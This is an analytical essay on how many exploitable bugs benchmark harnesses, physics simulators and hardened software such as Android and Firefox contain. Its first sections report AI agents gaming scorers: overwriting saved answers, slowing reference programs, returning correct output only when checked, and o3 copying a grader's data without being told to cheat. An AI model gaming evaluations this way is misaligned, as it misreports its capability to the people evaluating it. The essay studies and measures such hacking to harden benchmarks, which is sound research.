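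AgentBench's figures don't show that the target changed. The patch blocked the attack through the database tasks, and all 135 later wins came from another type of task, on which the first attack had scored nothing.

### Bugs to patch and designs to undo

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to their original design. They argue that where the agent and the scorer share a container, the flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone", since the agent can also replace the patched scoring code. In their view, the best predictor of whether patches held was whether the data that the scorer reads came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's.

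The patches to SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, stopped the agent's code from writing to the working folder, closed the network, and moved the program that interprets the results outside the container. After that, no attack succeeded on the 465 tasks that weren't in Python, but attacks still succeeded on 171 of the 266 Python tasks. One reason was that the clean-up removed dangerous settings files only from the top folder, while Python's testing tool also loads them from subfolders. This is an ordinary bug that another patch could fix.

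MLE-bench fits the explanation less well. Its patches moved the private answers out of the agent's container, the kind of separation Wang and colleagues recommend, yet the new attack won as many tasks as the old one. The benchmark's test questions come from public competition data and keep the original row numbers, so an agent with internet access could download the data and look up the answers. Separating the scorer protects the scoring but doesn't hide answers that are already public. The rule also came from looking back over ten benchmarks, so it needed an independent test.

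The Berkeley group ran three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where patching had worked. The share of tasks that BenchJack could win fell in every round, ending at zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10 per cent on the other two. This is good evidence that repeated repair can work on a sound design. It doesn't show how an average benchmark would fare, because the researchers had picked these four for their response to the first round. The improvement is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests, because the summary describes a fall from near 100 per cent but AgentBench started at 33.

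### What a failed attack shows

BenchJack's agent could read all of the source code and was told to find flaws, so its near-perfect scores show what a well-informed attacker can achieve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in ordinary tests, and some of the attacks might be hard for a model to devise during a test.

Attackers succeed less often when they cannot see the scoring code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without showing them that code. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports the same number of cheating runs,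 3,632, but puts the total at 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22 per cent. The two papers differ most on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the first counts 13 of 89 tasks as exploitable and the second counts 47. Even the higher count is far below the result for BenchJack, which exploited every Terminal-Bench task.

Wang and colleagues call WebArena and OSWorld "unhackable" after the third round, but this only means that BenchJack no longer found a working attack. Claude Code served as both attacker and defender, so a kind of flaw it tends to overlook could have survived every round.

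Failed attacks can make a scorer look safe when it still has a bug, as an example from Zhong and colleagues shows. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors and are scored by how much faster those programs run than a reference program. One attacking agent, which could read the scoring code, noticed that it could raise its score by slowing the reference down. It found the reference program in memory, gave it pointless extra work, and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Agents without the scoring code never found this trick in 49 attempts at the same task, although the trick didn't strictly require the code.

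### Weaker agents defending against stronger ones

Anyone who hardens a harness today has to worry about models that don't exist yet. Zhong and colleagues looked for a way to prepare by having a weaker model do the hardening and a stronger one attack the result. Their method uses three agents:

- a hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task;
- a fixer changes the scoring code to block whatever worked;
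- a solver does the task honestly, to check that the new scoring code still accepts a real solution.

The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the rounds run out. The hacker is allowed to read the scoring code to make up for being weaker than the model that attacks the finished version, which is not allowed to read it. Fixers on different tasks also share repairs to any code the tasks have in common.

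When Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer, hardening worked much better on KernelBench than on Terminal-Bench. On KernelBench, the hacking success rate fell to zero, from 76 per cent for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. This test used a single task because the tasks in that part of the benchmark share one scoring program. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39 to 17 per cent, or from 50 to 39 per cent when the researchers told it about exploits others had already published.

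A scorer can resist attacks partly by rejecting valid solutions, as happened with the perfect result on KernelBench. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code. To save effort, the researchers had replaced the solver with one known solution, which happened not to load code that way and so did not reveal the problem.

In their October follow-up, Zeng and colleagues automatically moved the scoring code into a separate sandbox before any attack and repair, and copied across only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. In the Berkeley study's terms, this time they undid the design choice before patching the bugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna then hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks over as many as 15 rounds, and stronger models attacked them, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts by Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker.

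| State of the harness | Attacker has no extra information | Attacker knows published exploits | Attacker has the scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Scoring moved to a separate sandbox | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

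Separating the scorer from the agent accounted for most of the protection against published exploits. Those exploits mainly replace programs that the scorer depends on, and the agent could no longer reach those programs after the separation. When the researchers ran all the rounds of repair without separating the scorer, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts with the published exploits, compared with 5.2 per cent under the full method. This result supports the Berkeley explanation, which had lacked an independent test.

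Separation barely reduced the success rate of an attacker with the scoring code. The rounds of repair helped, but after them Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1 per cent of its attempts, and at least once on 71.6 per cent of the tasks. The other two attackers, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 49.3 and 40.2 per cent of their attempts. On KernelBench and on SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, success rates with the scoring code ranged from 44 to 81 per cent after hardening.

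So defences built by a weaker model do protect against stronger ones to a useful degree, as long as the stronger ones can't read the scoring code, but the weaker model needed to read it. When the researchers hid the scoring code from their own hacker, the finished defences did little to stop an informed Opus 5, which succeeded in 91.2 per cent of its attempts. The experiment can't show how the defences would do against a much larger gap in ability, since all of these models date from roughly the same period.

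### Agents that nobody told to cheat

All of these attackers were told to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts when told only to complete a task. The tasks included cleaning data and searching logs. The basic environment followed common practice in leaving the scoring scripts and some related files where the agent could find them. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It noticed a folder of the grader's data, found the right records listed there, and copied them.

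Thaman then hardened the environment by limiting which files agents could read, protecting the scoring code, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, and the models completed about as many tasks as before (82.8 per cent, compared with 83.2). o3 did the log search without a shortcut once it could no longer reach the grader's folder.

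This is the most encouraging figure for hardening in the four studies, and also the easiest to read too much into. How often agents exploit an environment depends on how much they need to, as well as on how many bugs it has. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the available shortcuts unchanged, none of the 13 models took fewer shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from none to 1.8 per cent, though an increase that small in a single model could be chance. An environment that is rarely exploited can therefore still have many bugs. The models in the study are also much less capable than those that Zeng and colleagues used as attackers, and Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless its designers keep adapting it to better models.

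### How the three views fare

The low cost of these repairs gives some support to the view that simulator exploits happen because nobody is defending the simulator. Zeng and colleagues estimate that hardening a Terminal-Bench task cost about $1.45 in model fees. Hardening cut the success rate of Opus 5, when given no extra information, from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent. Bugs this cheap to remove were probably there because nobody had looked for them.

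The same people also need hardened software to resist attackers who know it well, and the results are less useful for that. The source code of V8 and of the Linux kernel is public, so the last column of the table is the closer comparison, and it ends at 63.1 per cent. But real hardened targets have had years of expert attention, and a few dollars of automated repair are weak evidence of what that achieves. The figure was still falling slowly when the experiment stopped. The first two rounds of repair lowered it by 19 percentage points and the last five by only 4.

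The attacks and repairs between the rounds are the best evidence for the view that every design leaves something out. In one KernelBench task, the agent had to write a faster program for averaging a large table of numbers. The first attack overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros. After a repair, the hacker read the saved answers instead. When the fixer stopped that, the hacker altered the reference program. After the next repair, the hacker's program computed correct results when the scorer was checking them and returned zeros when the scorer was timing it. The fixer made the scorer check the timed results as well, so the hacker computed the answer once, stored it and returned the stored copy on every run. The fifth repair gave the program new numbers on each run, and the next three attacks failed.

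The experiment produced five exploits in a row and then stopped after three failed attempts by a fairly weak hacker, so it can't settle whether the bugs eventually run out. Like a browser, the scorer has to run a program supplied by the attacker, and moving the scorer elsewhere can't remove that exposure. On KernelBench, an Opus 5 that had the scoring code still won 92.5 per cent of its attempts after separation and 81.1 per cent after all the repairs.

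The most directly supported view is that each target needs its own evidence. BenchJack used the same auditor, rules and kind of defender on ten harnesses, and after one round of patches its success rate ranged from 6 to 100 per cent. An agent had beaten the original version of nearly every harness, so knowing this about a particular harness would not have helped anyone predict which end of that range its patched version would fall at.

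Knowing the design would have helped, however, so evidence from one target applies to another when the two share code or place their trust boundaries in the same way. In the June study, every line of the final scoring code for the KernelBench test task came from repairs that fixers had made while working on other tasks. But a harness that lets the agent act as administrator on the machine that scores its work has very little code or trust-boundary design in common with a browser that confines each web page to a sandbox.

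## How many bugs each kind of code contains

One way to test whether hardened code has far fewer usable bugs than a simulator is to compare their vulnerability densities, or known vulnerabilities per million lines. For example, a program of 200,000 lines with 30 known vulnerabilities has a density of 150. Density is hard to interpret because it covers only the vulnerabilities that people have found, and the number found depends largely on how hard they have looked.

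### What vulnerability density leaves out

Suppose a video decoder and a physics simulator each have 100,000 lines and 100 vulnerabilities. Security researchers have searched the decoder for years and found 80. Someone has found one in the simulator by accident. If the developers have fixed every reported vulnerability, the decoder has 20 left and the simulator has 99. But the recorded density is 800 vulnerabilities per million lines for the decoder and 10 for the simulator, so the simulator looks eighty times safer.

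According to Help Net Security's *Fortinet patches critical FortiOS flaws found with AI help* (2026), Fortinet, which makes firewalls and other network equipment, first had AI models examine its products as an outside attacker would, with only the compiled firmware. The models found few exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of the findings came after Fortinet gave them the source code. In more than 100 tests of 30 product families, about 40 per cent of the findings were real vulnerabilities, 30 per cent were false alarms and 30 per cent were suggestions for improvement, so the raw count was about two and a half times the number of real vulnerabilities.

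Even a careful search doesn't establish how many bugs a program contains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security company Forescout used AI to find four new vulnerabilities in OpenNDS, a widely deployed program. One was in code that Forescout's researchers had already analysed by hand.

People also have to agree on what counts as one vulnerability. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps. The agents succeeded in 77 test configurations but found only 19 distinct vulnerabilities, because several configurations could lead to the same one.

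Flaws in research code can go uncounted. The project's developers reported 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities, excluding any caused solely by their own benchmark code. That exclusion makes sense in a list of flaws in other people's apps, but nobody else is likely to catalogue the benchmark's flaws. Similarly, the 219 flaws that BenchJack reported were already in the ten harnesses before the audit, when hardly anyone had a reason to list them.

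### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. One of their methods, capture-recapture, is to catch some fish, tag and release them, then catch a second batch. If many of the second batch have tags, the lake probably doesn't hold many more fish than the ones already caught. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) applies this method to networks of causes and effects, and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

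For example, two teams search the same program independently. Team A finds 40 bugs, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team B has found 12 of team A's 40 bugs, or 30 per cent. If team A's bugs are a fair sample, team B has also found about 30 per cent of all the bugs, so the program contains about 100. The teams have found 58 different bugs between them, so about 42 are left to find. In general, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of bugs on both. If 24 bugs were on both lists, the estimate would be 50, with four left to find.

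The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but they seldom are, because some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and each team finds 60 per cent of the easy bugs and 10 per cent of the hard ones, or 35 in total. On average, the teams will have 18.5 bugs in common (18 easy and 0.5 hard), so the formula gives 35 × 35 ÷ 18.5, or about 66 bugs instead of 100. The estimate will be far too high if the teams have different specialities, such as memory errors and faulty permission checks, because they will find almost none of the same bugs.

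*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two ways for a software developer to estimate how many vulnerabilities its code contains. A code-review team can record the vulnerabilities it finds but leave them unfixed until a testing team has searched the same code, so that the developer can compare what the two teams found. Or the developer can plant some vulnerabilities and see how many the testers find. If they find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 real ones, they have probably found about three-quarters of the real ones and missed about ten, provided that the planted bugs were as hard to find. Either estimate soon goes out of date if programmers keep adding code.

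Capture-recapture is hard to apply to fuzzing. As *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out, it often isn't clear whether two inputs that crash a program have revealed the same vulnerability, and the results don't meet the method's requirement of independence. On this account, 300 hours of fuzzing without a discovery provide little or no information about how many vulnerabilities remain.

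*STADS* (2018) is more optimistic, and also borrows from ecology. It treats each distinct behaviour of a program as a species. It estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of inputs the fuzzer has tried. If a fuzzer has tried ten million inputs and 20 behaviours have appeared once each, the estimate is one in 500,000. When no error has appeared yet, an input that triggered one would reveal a new species, so the chance of an error on the next input can't be higher than the chance of a new species.

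These two positions are compatible, because the species method estimates the odds that more of the same fuzzing will find a new bug. An attacker who can read the code may construct an input that triggers a bug, even if the fuzzer was unlikely to produce that input.

### Physics engines

In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) tested four physics engines, which calculate how objects move in a simulator: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi Graphics' Taichi and Stanford's Nimble. Production physics engines have tens to hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

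Physics engines seldom crash when they miscalculate, so Xiao and colleagues used the laws of physics to recognise mistakes. In a system without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't end in exactly the same final state if the same forces act on both. An engine that gives the same result for both must have a bug.

They also checked the gradients that these engines calculate, which a learning program uses to adjust its actions. The fuzzer shifted a starting state slightly, then used the engine's gradients to try to undo the shift's effect. Correct gradients should recover the original result.

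Xiao and colleagues tried 10,000 inputs on each of eight combinations of engine and scene, with scenes that included balls, robot arms and soft bodies. In about 20 days of testing, 5,932 inputs, or about 7 per cent, produced wrong simulations. More than 20 inputs crashed an engine. The researchers took these crashes as a sign of serious security problems such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

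We can't calculate a bug density from this because the study counted failing inputs rather than distinct bugs. One wrong formula can spoil thousands of simulations, and the fuzzer was designed to favour inputs that seemed more likely to fail. Developers had fixed two bugs when the paper appeared. If the four engines had 400,000 lines between them, two bugs would be 5 per million lines, while a separate bug for each of the 5,932 failing inputs would be nearly 15,000 per million. The true density would be somewhere in that range, which is too wide for a useful comparison with other code.

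An AI agent also couldn't exploit all of these bugs. Wrong gradients can spoil its training without giving it anything to exploit. The fuzzer could choose the starting state, whereas an agent usually has to reach a state through its own actions and gain something from it. But the tests excluded friction, so they could have missed bugs that an agent would encounter whenever it pushed a box across a floor.

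Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 500 video clips of physics failures in finished games and 500 of normal play, mostly from YouTube. They sorted the failures into 17 types. Violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street, made up 40 per cent, violations of Newton's laws 28 per cent, impossible body movements 14 per cent and faulty collisions 13 per cent. Players had chosen to post these failures, and the researchers found them by searching for terms such as "physics glitches". The researchers also chose to have equal numbers of faulty and normal clips, so the collection can't show how often games fail.

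Their detection results are more useful for judging other bug counts. The best automatic method correctly judged whether a clip contained a failure 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Li and colleagues also observe that existing tests of software built on physics engines check mainly for crashes, so many failures go unnoticed until users run into them. A short list of known bugs in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that the simulator has few bugs. Neither study reports the number of distinct bugs per line of code.

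### Production code with little hardening

Devices such as building controllers and medical equipment use a component called a TCP/IP stack to communicate over a network. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes how Forescout searched ten of these stacks in 2026 with a system based on Anthropic's Claude models. Ordinary scanners flagged suspicious patterns in the code, and AI agents judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit them. The system then tried to run the software and trigger each flaw, and researchers stepped in where needed. The search produced 362 findings, or 312 after the team removed duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new.

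Raw counts would again have been misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* gives a cost of $2.58 per finding, calculated by dividing the $935 Forescout spent on automated code inspection by all 362 initial findings. The inspection cost more than $9 per confirmed vulnerability, not counting about 80 hours of validation.

Forescout's earlier, mostly manual investigation found 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks over 18 months, according to *Project Memoria*. That is about seven per stack, compared with ten per stack in the AI search. Seven of the ten stacks in the AI search had also been in the earlier investigation, so experts had already given many of these programs some attention.

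Forescout compared its results with 82 already known vulnerabilities and found that the system had rediscovered 33 of them. If all 82 were in the ten stacks, we can treat this as a capture-recapture experiment. The system found 99 vulnerabilities in total, so the estimate for the ten stacks is 82 × 99 ÷ 33, or 246. The known and new ones add up to 148, which leaves an estimated 98 undiscovered.

This estimate is rough because the searches weren't independent. Forescout's team had used records of earlier investigations to write 32 scanning rules, which steered the system towards familiar kinds of bug. The system was also better at finding memory errors than faults of logic or design. If the earlier researchers had similar strengths, the overlap is larger than independent searches would produce, and the estimate is too low. But three of the stacks hadn't been in the earlier investigation, so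 bugs in them were less likely to match known ones, which makes the estimate too high.

*The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a much larger search. In two months, Unit 42's automated system, NOVA, searched 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of 3.6 per project. NOVA accepted a suspected flaw only after writing a working demonstration of it and replaying that demonstration in a clean environment. The averages in the last column are calculated from Unit 42's totals.

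| Language group | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java and related languages | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |
| All | 3,915 | 14,090 | 3.6 |

Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that the findings are distributed very unevenly, which the overall average doesn't show. The four smallest groups together contain only 82 projects but account for more than half of the findings, or about 97 per project, while the other 3,833 projects average 1.6.

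Much of this difference probably comes from size. The small groups include big web platforms and enterprise servers, whereas most of the scanned projects had fewer than 10,000 lines. Unit 42 doesn't give the amount of code in each group, so nobody can calculate their densities, which might even rank in the opposite order. For example, a 1,000-line package with 1.3 vulnerabilities would have 1,300 per million lines, while a million-line web platform with 161 vulnerabilities would have 161 per million.

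The total may also include some flaws more than once. Unit 42 describes 1,280 flaws in packages that other programs use, and 4,141 cases in which another program could reach one of those flaws through its own code. If the 14,090 includes these 4,141 cases, which is unclear from the report, there are just under 10,000 separate flaws.

Outsiders can't check any of this yet. Help Net Security notes that Unit 42 has not named any affected projects, published any CVE identifiers, or said when it reported the flaws to the maintainers. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection for unpatched software and advertises it in the same report, which makes independent confirmation more important.

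The count also depends on which kinds of flaw a search covers. Only 8 per cent of the flaws NOVA found were in categories that fuzzers handle well, such as memory errors, so a search limited to those categories would have missed the rest.

Hardening can make a project's record look worse, because each vulnerability found and fixed adds to the recorded total. By August 2023, OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, or about ten per project. That is nearly three times as many per project as in NOVA, partly because years of fuzzing have uncovered so many.

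Unit 42 also had several AI models search the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. The two therefore shared at most 46, so the capture-recapture formula puts the total number of vulnerabilities at 235 × 139 ÷ 46, or about 710, at least. Together, the two models found at most 374. The formula's estimate may be too high, because different models tended to cover different parts of a large program, as Unit 42 observed. Still, the small overlap suggests that one search of lightly hardened code can miss many vulnerabilities.

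### Android's C, C++ and Rust

Google has hardened Android, its phone operating system, for more than a decade. It fuzzes the code, pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and equips many devices with protections such as Scudo, a memory manager that can turn some memory errors into harmless crashes. Google (2022) still reported a historical density of more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in many of Android's C and C++ components, such as those for media, Bluetooth and NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the density for C and C++ at close to one memory-safety vulnerability per thousand lines.

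These components handle data from strangers, so researchers and attackers have good reason to concentrate on them. Other parts of Android may have lower vulnerability densities. The figure also counts vulnerabilities that Google has since fixed, so it doesn't measure how many remain in a phone today.

Vander Stoep estimates Rust's density at 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, based on one vulnerability in roughly five million lines. It was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads image files. The bug was in a block marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't check. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust is in such blocks. Google fixed the bug before any public release, and Scudo would have prevented attackers from exploiting it.

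A rate based on one event is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities occur independently and at a constant rate per line, the number in five million lines follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding exactly k is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where λ is the expected number. We can use this formula to find a 95 per cent confidence interval for λ, which excludes the values that would make a count of one surprising.

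- **Lower limit:** if λ were 0.025, the chance of finding one or more would be 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5 per cent.
- **Upper limit:** if λ were 5.57, the chance of finding one or none would be e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57), which is also about 2.5 per cent.

Dividing both limits by five gives a range of about 0.005 to 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines. The central estimate for Rust is 5,000 times lower than the figure for C and C++, and even the top of the range is about 900 times lower. A single event is therefore enough to show a very large difference, although the Rust figure could be anywhere in a 200-fold range. In 2022, when Google had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in 1.5 million lines of Android's Rust, the same method would have given an upper limit of about 2.5 per million lines.

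The interval accounts only for random variation. Android's Rust grew from about 1.5 million to 5 million lines in the three years before Vander Stoep's post, so most of it was new, and people had had less time to look for bugs in it than in the C and C++. If they have found only a third of the vulnerabilities they will eventually find, the central estimate rises to 0.6, which is still less than a thousandth of the figure for C and C++.

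More importantly, both densities cover only memory-safety vulnerabilities. These made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 but less than 20 per cent in 2025. According to Google's 2022 figures, other kinds made up the difference. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, while the total in the security bulletins stayed at around 20 a month. Many of the others were logic errors, which Rust doesn't rule out. The other kinds tend to be less serious, however. In 2022 memory-safety vulnerabilities were 36 per cent of the total but 86 per cent of those that Google rated critical.

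Code also becomes safer as it ages. Google (2024) describes vulnerabilities as decaying exponentially. If their average lifetime is L years, the share left after t years is e^(−t/L). Google simulated a codebase like Android's using an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which leaves e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent, of the vulnerabilities after five years. Five-year-old code would then have 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, it would have 3.4 times fewer.

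However, vulnerabilities disappear because people find and fix them, so Android's rate reflects how much effort people put into searching Android. If nobody checks a simulator for exploitable bugs, those bugs could last for as long as people use it. The measured lifetimes also cover only vulnerabilities that somebody found, so they may leave out the ones that last longest.

Some vulnerabilities last a long time even in Android. If the average lifetime is 2.5 years, about 9 per cent should survive for six years. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes one that lasted that long, in a service that developers use to control a phone from a computer. The phone was supposed to accept only computers its owner had approved. But when a computer presented the wrong type of certificate, the checking function returned −1, and the program treated any nonzero number as approval. The bug had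 been in every Android release since 2020, and Google patched it in May 2026.

### What a like-for-like comparison would take

Nobody appears to have published a like-for-like comparison of research code and hardened code. The simulator study counted inputs, the harness audits counted flaws per benchmark, Unit 42 counted findings per project, and Google counted one class of vulnerability per million lines. The people searching also had different tools, amounts of time and reasons to look.

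Existing methods could provide a proper comparison.

1. Choose simulators, harnesses and hardened programs at random from lists drawn up beforehand, and measure how much of each program's code an agent or attacker can influence.
2. Write a threat model for each one, so that a bug counts only if it lets someone break a stated rule. For a simulator, the rule might be that an agent can't raise its score by breaking the physical laws that the designers intended.
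3. Have the same AI system search every program, with the source code and the same budget per thousand lines, and require a working demonstration of each bug.
4. Plant bugs in every program to measure what share the system finds.
5. Repeat the search with a different system and compare the overlap.

The planted bugs are needed because a search may find a much larger share of the bugs in one kind of code than in another. Suppose the system finds 45 bugs in a simulator and 9 in the same amount of browser code, where earlier searches have already removed the easy bugs. In tests with planted bugs that are as hard to find as the real ones, the system finds 90 per cent of them in the simulator and 30 per cent in the browser. The estimated totals are therefore 50 and 30, so the simulator has about 1.7 times as many bugs as the browser code, not the five times that the raw counts suggest.

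Microsoft tested MDASH, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities, on a private driver in which it had planted 21 bugs. MDASH found all of them with no false alarms, though a perfect score on 21 bugs is still consistent with a true success rate as low as 84 per cent. Microsoft also tested MDASH on vulnerabilities it had confirmed over the previous five years in two Windows components, and the system found 96 per cent of them in one and all of them in the other. Forescout's system rediscovered only 40 per cent of the known vulnerabilities used for comparison. Both kinds of test may overstate a system's ability, since planted bugs can be easier to find than natural ones, and an AI model's training data may have included information about old vulnerabilities.

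The evidence that hardened code has fewer exploitable bugs per line than research code is so far indirect. BenchJack broke all ten of its harnesses, while Anthropic's Mythos model found only one new vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Hackaday suggested that the curl result might reflect the maturity of the code. Together with Google's finding about age, these results make it fairly clear that hardened code has a lower rate of exploitable bugs, but not how much lower.

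A program with fewer bugs per line can still have more bugs in total if it is large enough. Suppose a simulator has 100,000 lines of code and 1,000 exploitable bugs per million lines, while a browser has 30 million lines and 10 exploitable bugs per million. The simulator has 100 exploitable bugs and the browser has 300, though the browser's are spread much more thinly and are probably harder to find.

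## What AI systems have found in audited and fuzzed C and C++ code

If auditing and fuzzing have removed nearly all of a program's bugs, even the best searcher should find very few more. In 2026 AI systems searched several of the best-defended C and C++ programs, and the maintainers checked the reports. One search found 271 security bugs in the Firefox browser. Another found one minor vulnerability in the transfer program curl, but curl's maintainers published about fifty more over the next five months.

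### Firefox

Mozilla had been hardening Firefox for years before AI could help. The browser runs each website in a separate sandbox, and some of its code is written in Rust. Mozilla also fuzzes the code and employs a team to attack it. In February 2026 it began to search the code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* reports that the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and that 14 of the 22 bugs were of high severity. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and fixed another 271 bugs in Firefox 150, released in April.

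In May, Mozilla reported in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as opening a web page, can trigger the bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't need unusual and complicated steps from the victim. Outsiders couldn't tell how serious the 271 were from the earlier security notice for Firefox 150, which listed more than 40 vulnerabilities and credited only three to Claude. Mozilla groups the bugs that its own staff find, and three of its entries in the notice covered 316 bugs between them. The three vulnerabilities credited to Claude came from an earlier batch. Before Mozilla published the severity figures, SecurityWeek had inferred from the notice, in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, that many of the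 rest were probably less severe.

The bugs are well established because the AI system had to write a test that made the browser fail, and Mozilla's engineers then reviewed and fixed each case. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. The severity ratings are less certain. Mozilla bases them on the type of memory error a test reveals and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. It doesn't usually build an exploit to confirm this. The 180 bugs are therefore serious faults that a web page can reach, but in most cases one alone would not be enough to take over Firefox.

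Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Besides the 271, the April total included 41 bugs reported by outsiders and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. Mythos Preview found about a third of those 111, which were fixed in other releases. Other AI models found another third, and fuzzing and other older methods found the rest. The older methods therefore accounted for around 37 of the bugs fixed in April, more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025.

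Mozilla included more of these fixes in versions 150.0.1 and 150.0.2 and wrote in May that it had not yet found all the bugs. It was still directing the system to particular files and functions, chosen partly by people and partly by automated signals, so 271 is a minimum for the number of bugs this method could find.

The jump from 22 to 271 shows that the first AI search missed most of the findable bugs. Mozilla credits the increase to both a better model and its own search system, which it built on top of its fuzzing equipment. It ran many copies of the system in parallel, each on one file, and refined the instructions. Its experiments with older models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms to be useful. The big improvement came when the system could run its own tests and discard any suspected bug it couldn't reproduce.

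### Old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and OpenSSL

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described flaws that the model had found in two other long-established programs. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The other, a 16-year-old flaw, was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem.

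The age of these flaws shows that experts can examine code for decades and still miss a bug. The flaws are much weaker evidence of how many bugs are left, because Anthropic chose the examples and outsiders don't know how many searches found nothing.

OpenSSL, the library that encrypts a large part of the web's traffic, provides a broader sample. Its developers fixed twelve vulnerabilities in January 2026, and AISLE, a security company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, claimed to have discovered all of them. The developers rated one high severity, one moderate and ten low. Twelve finds are unlikely to be luck, but the ratings suggest that even a very good search of a library this well audited turns up mostly minor flaws.

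### Why fuzzed code still holds bugs

A line of code can run five million times in testing and still be wrong. A fuzzer favours inputs that reach new parts of the program, but whether a line fails depends on the program's state, meaning everything it has in memory at that moment. The fuzzer can reach the line repeatedly without producing the state that makes it fail.

If a line of code reads a four-byte number from a file and fails for only one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values, a fuzzer that runs the line five million times with random values has about one chance in 860 of triggering the failure. If the failure requires two such numbers to each have one particular value in the same run, the chance falls to about one in 3.7 trillion. Real fuzzers improve on these odds by deliberately trying extreme values such as zero, though they also waste many attempts on near-copies of old inputs.

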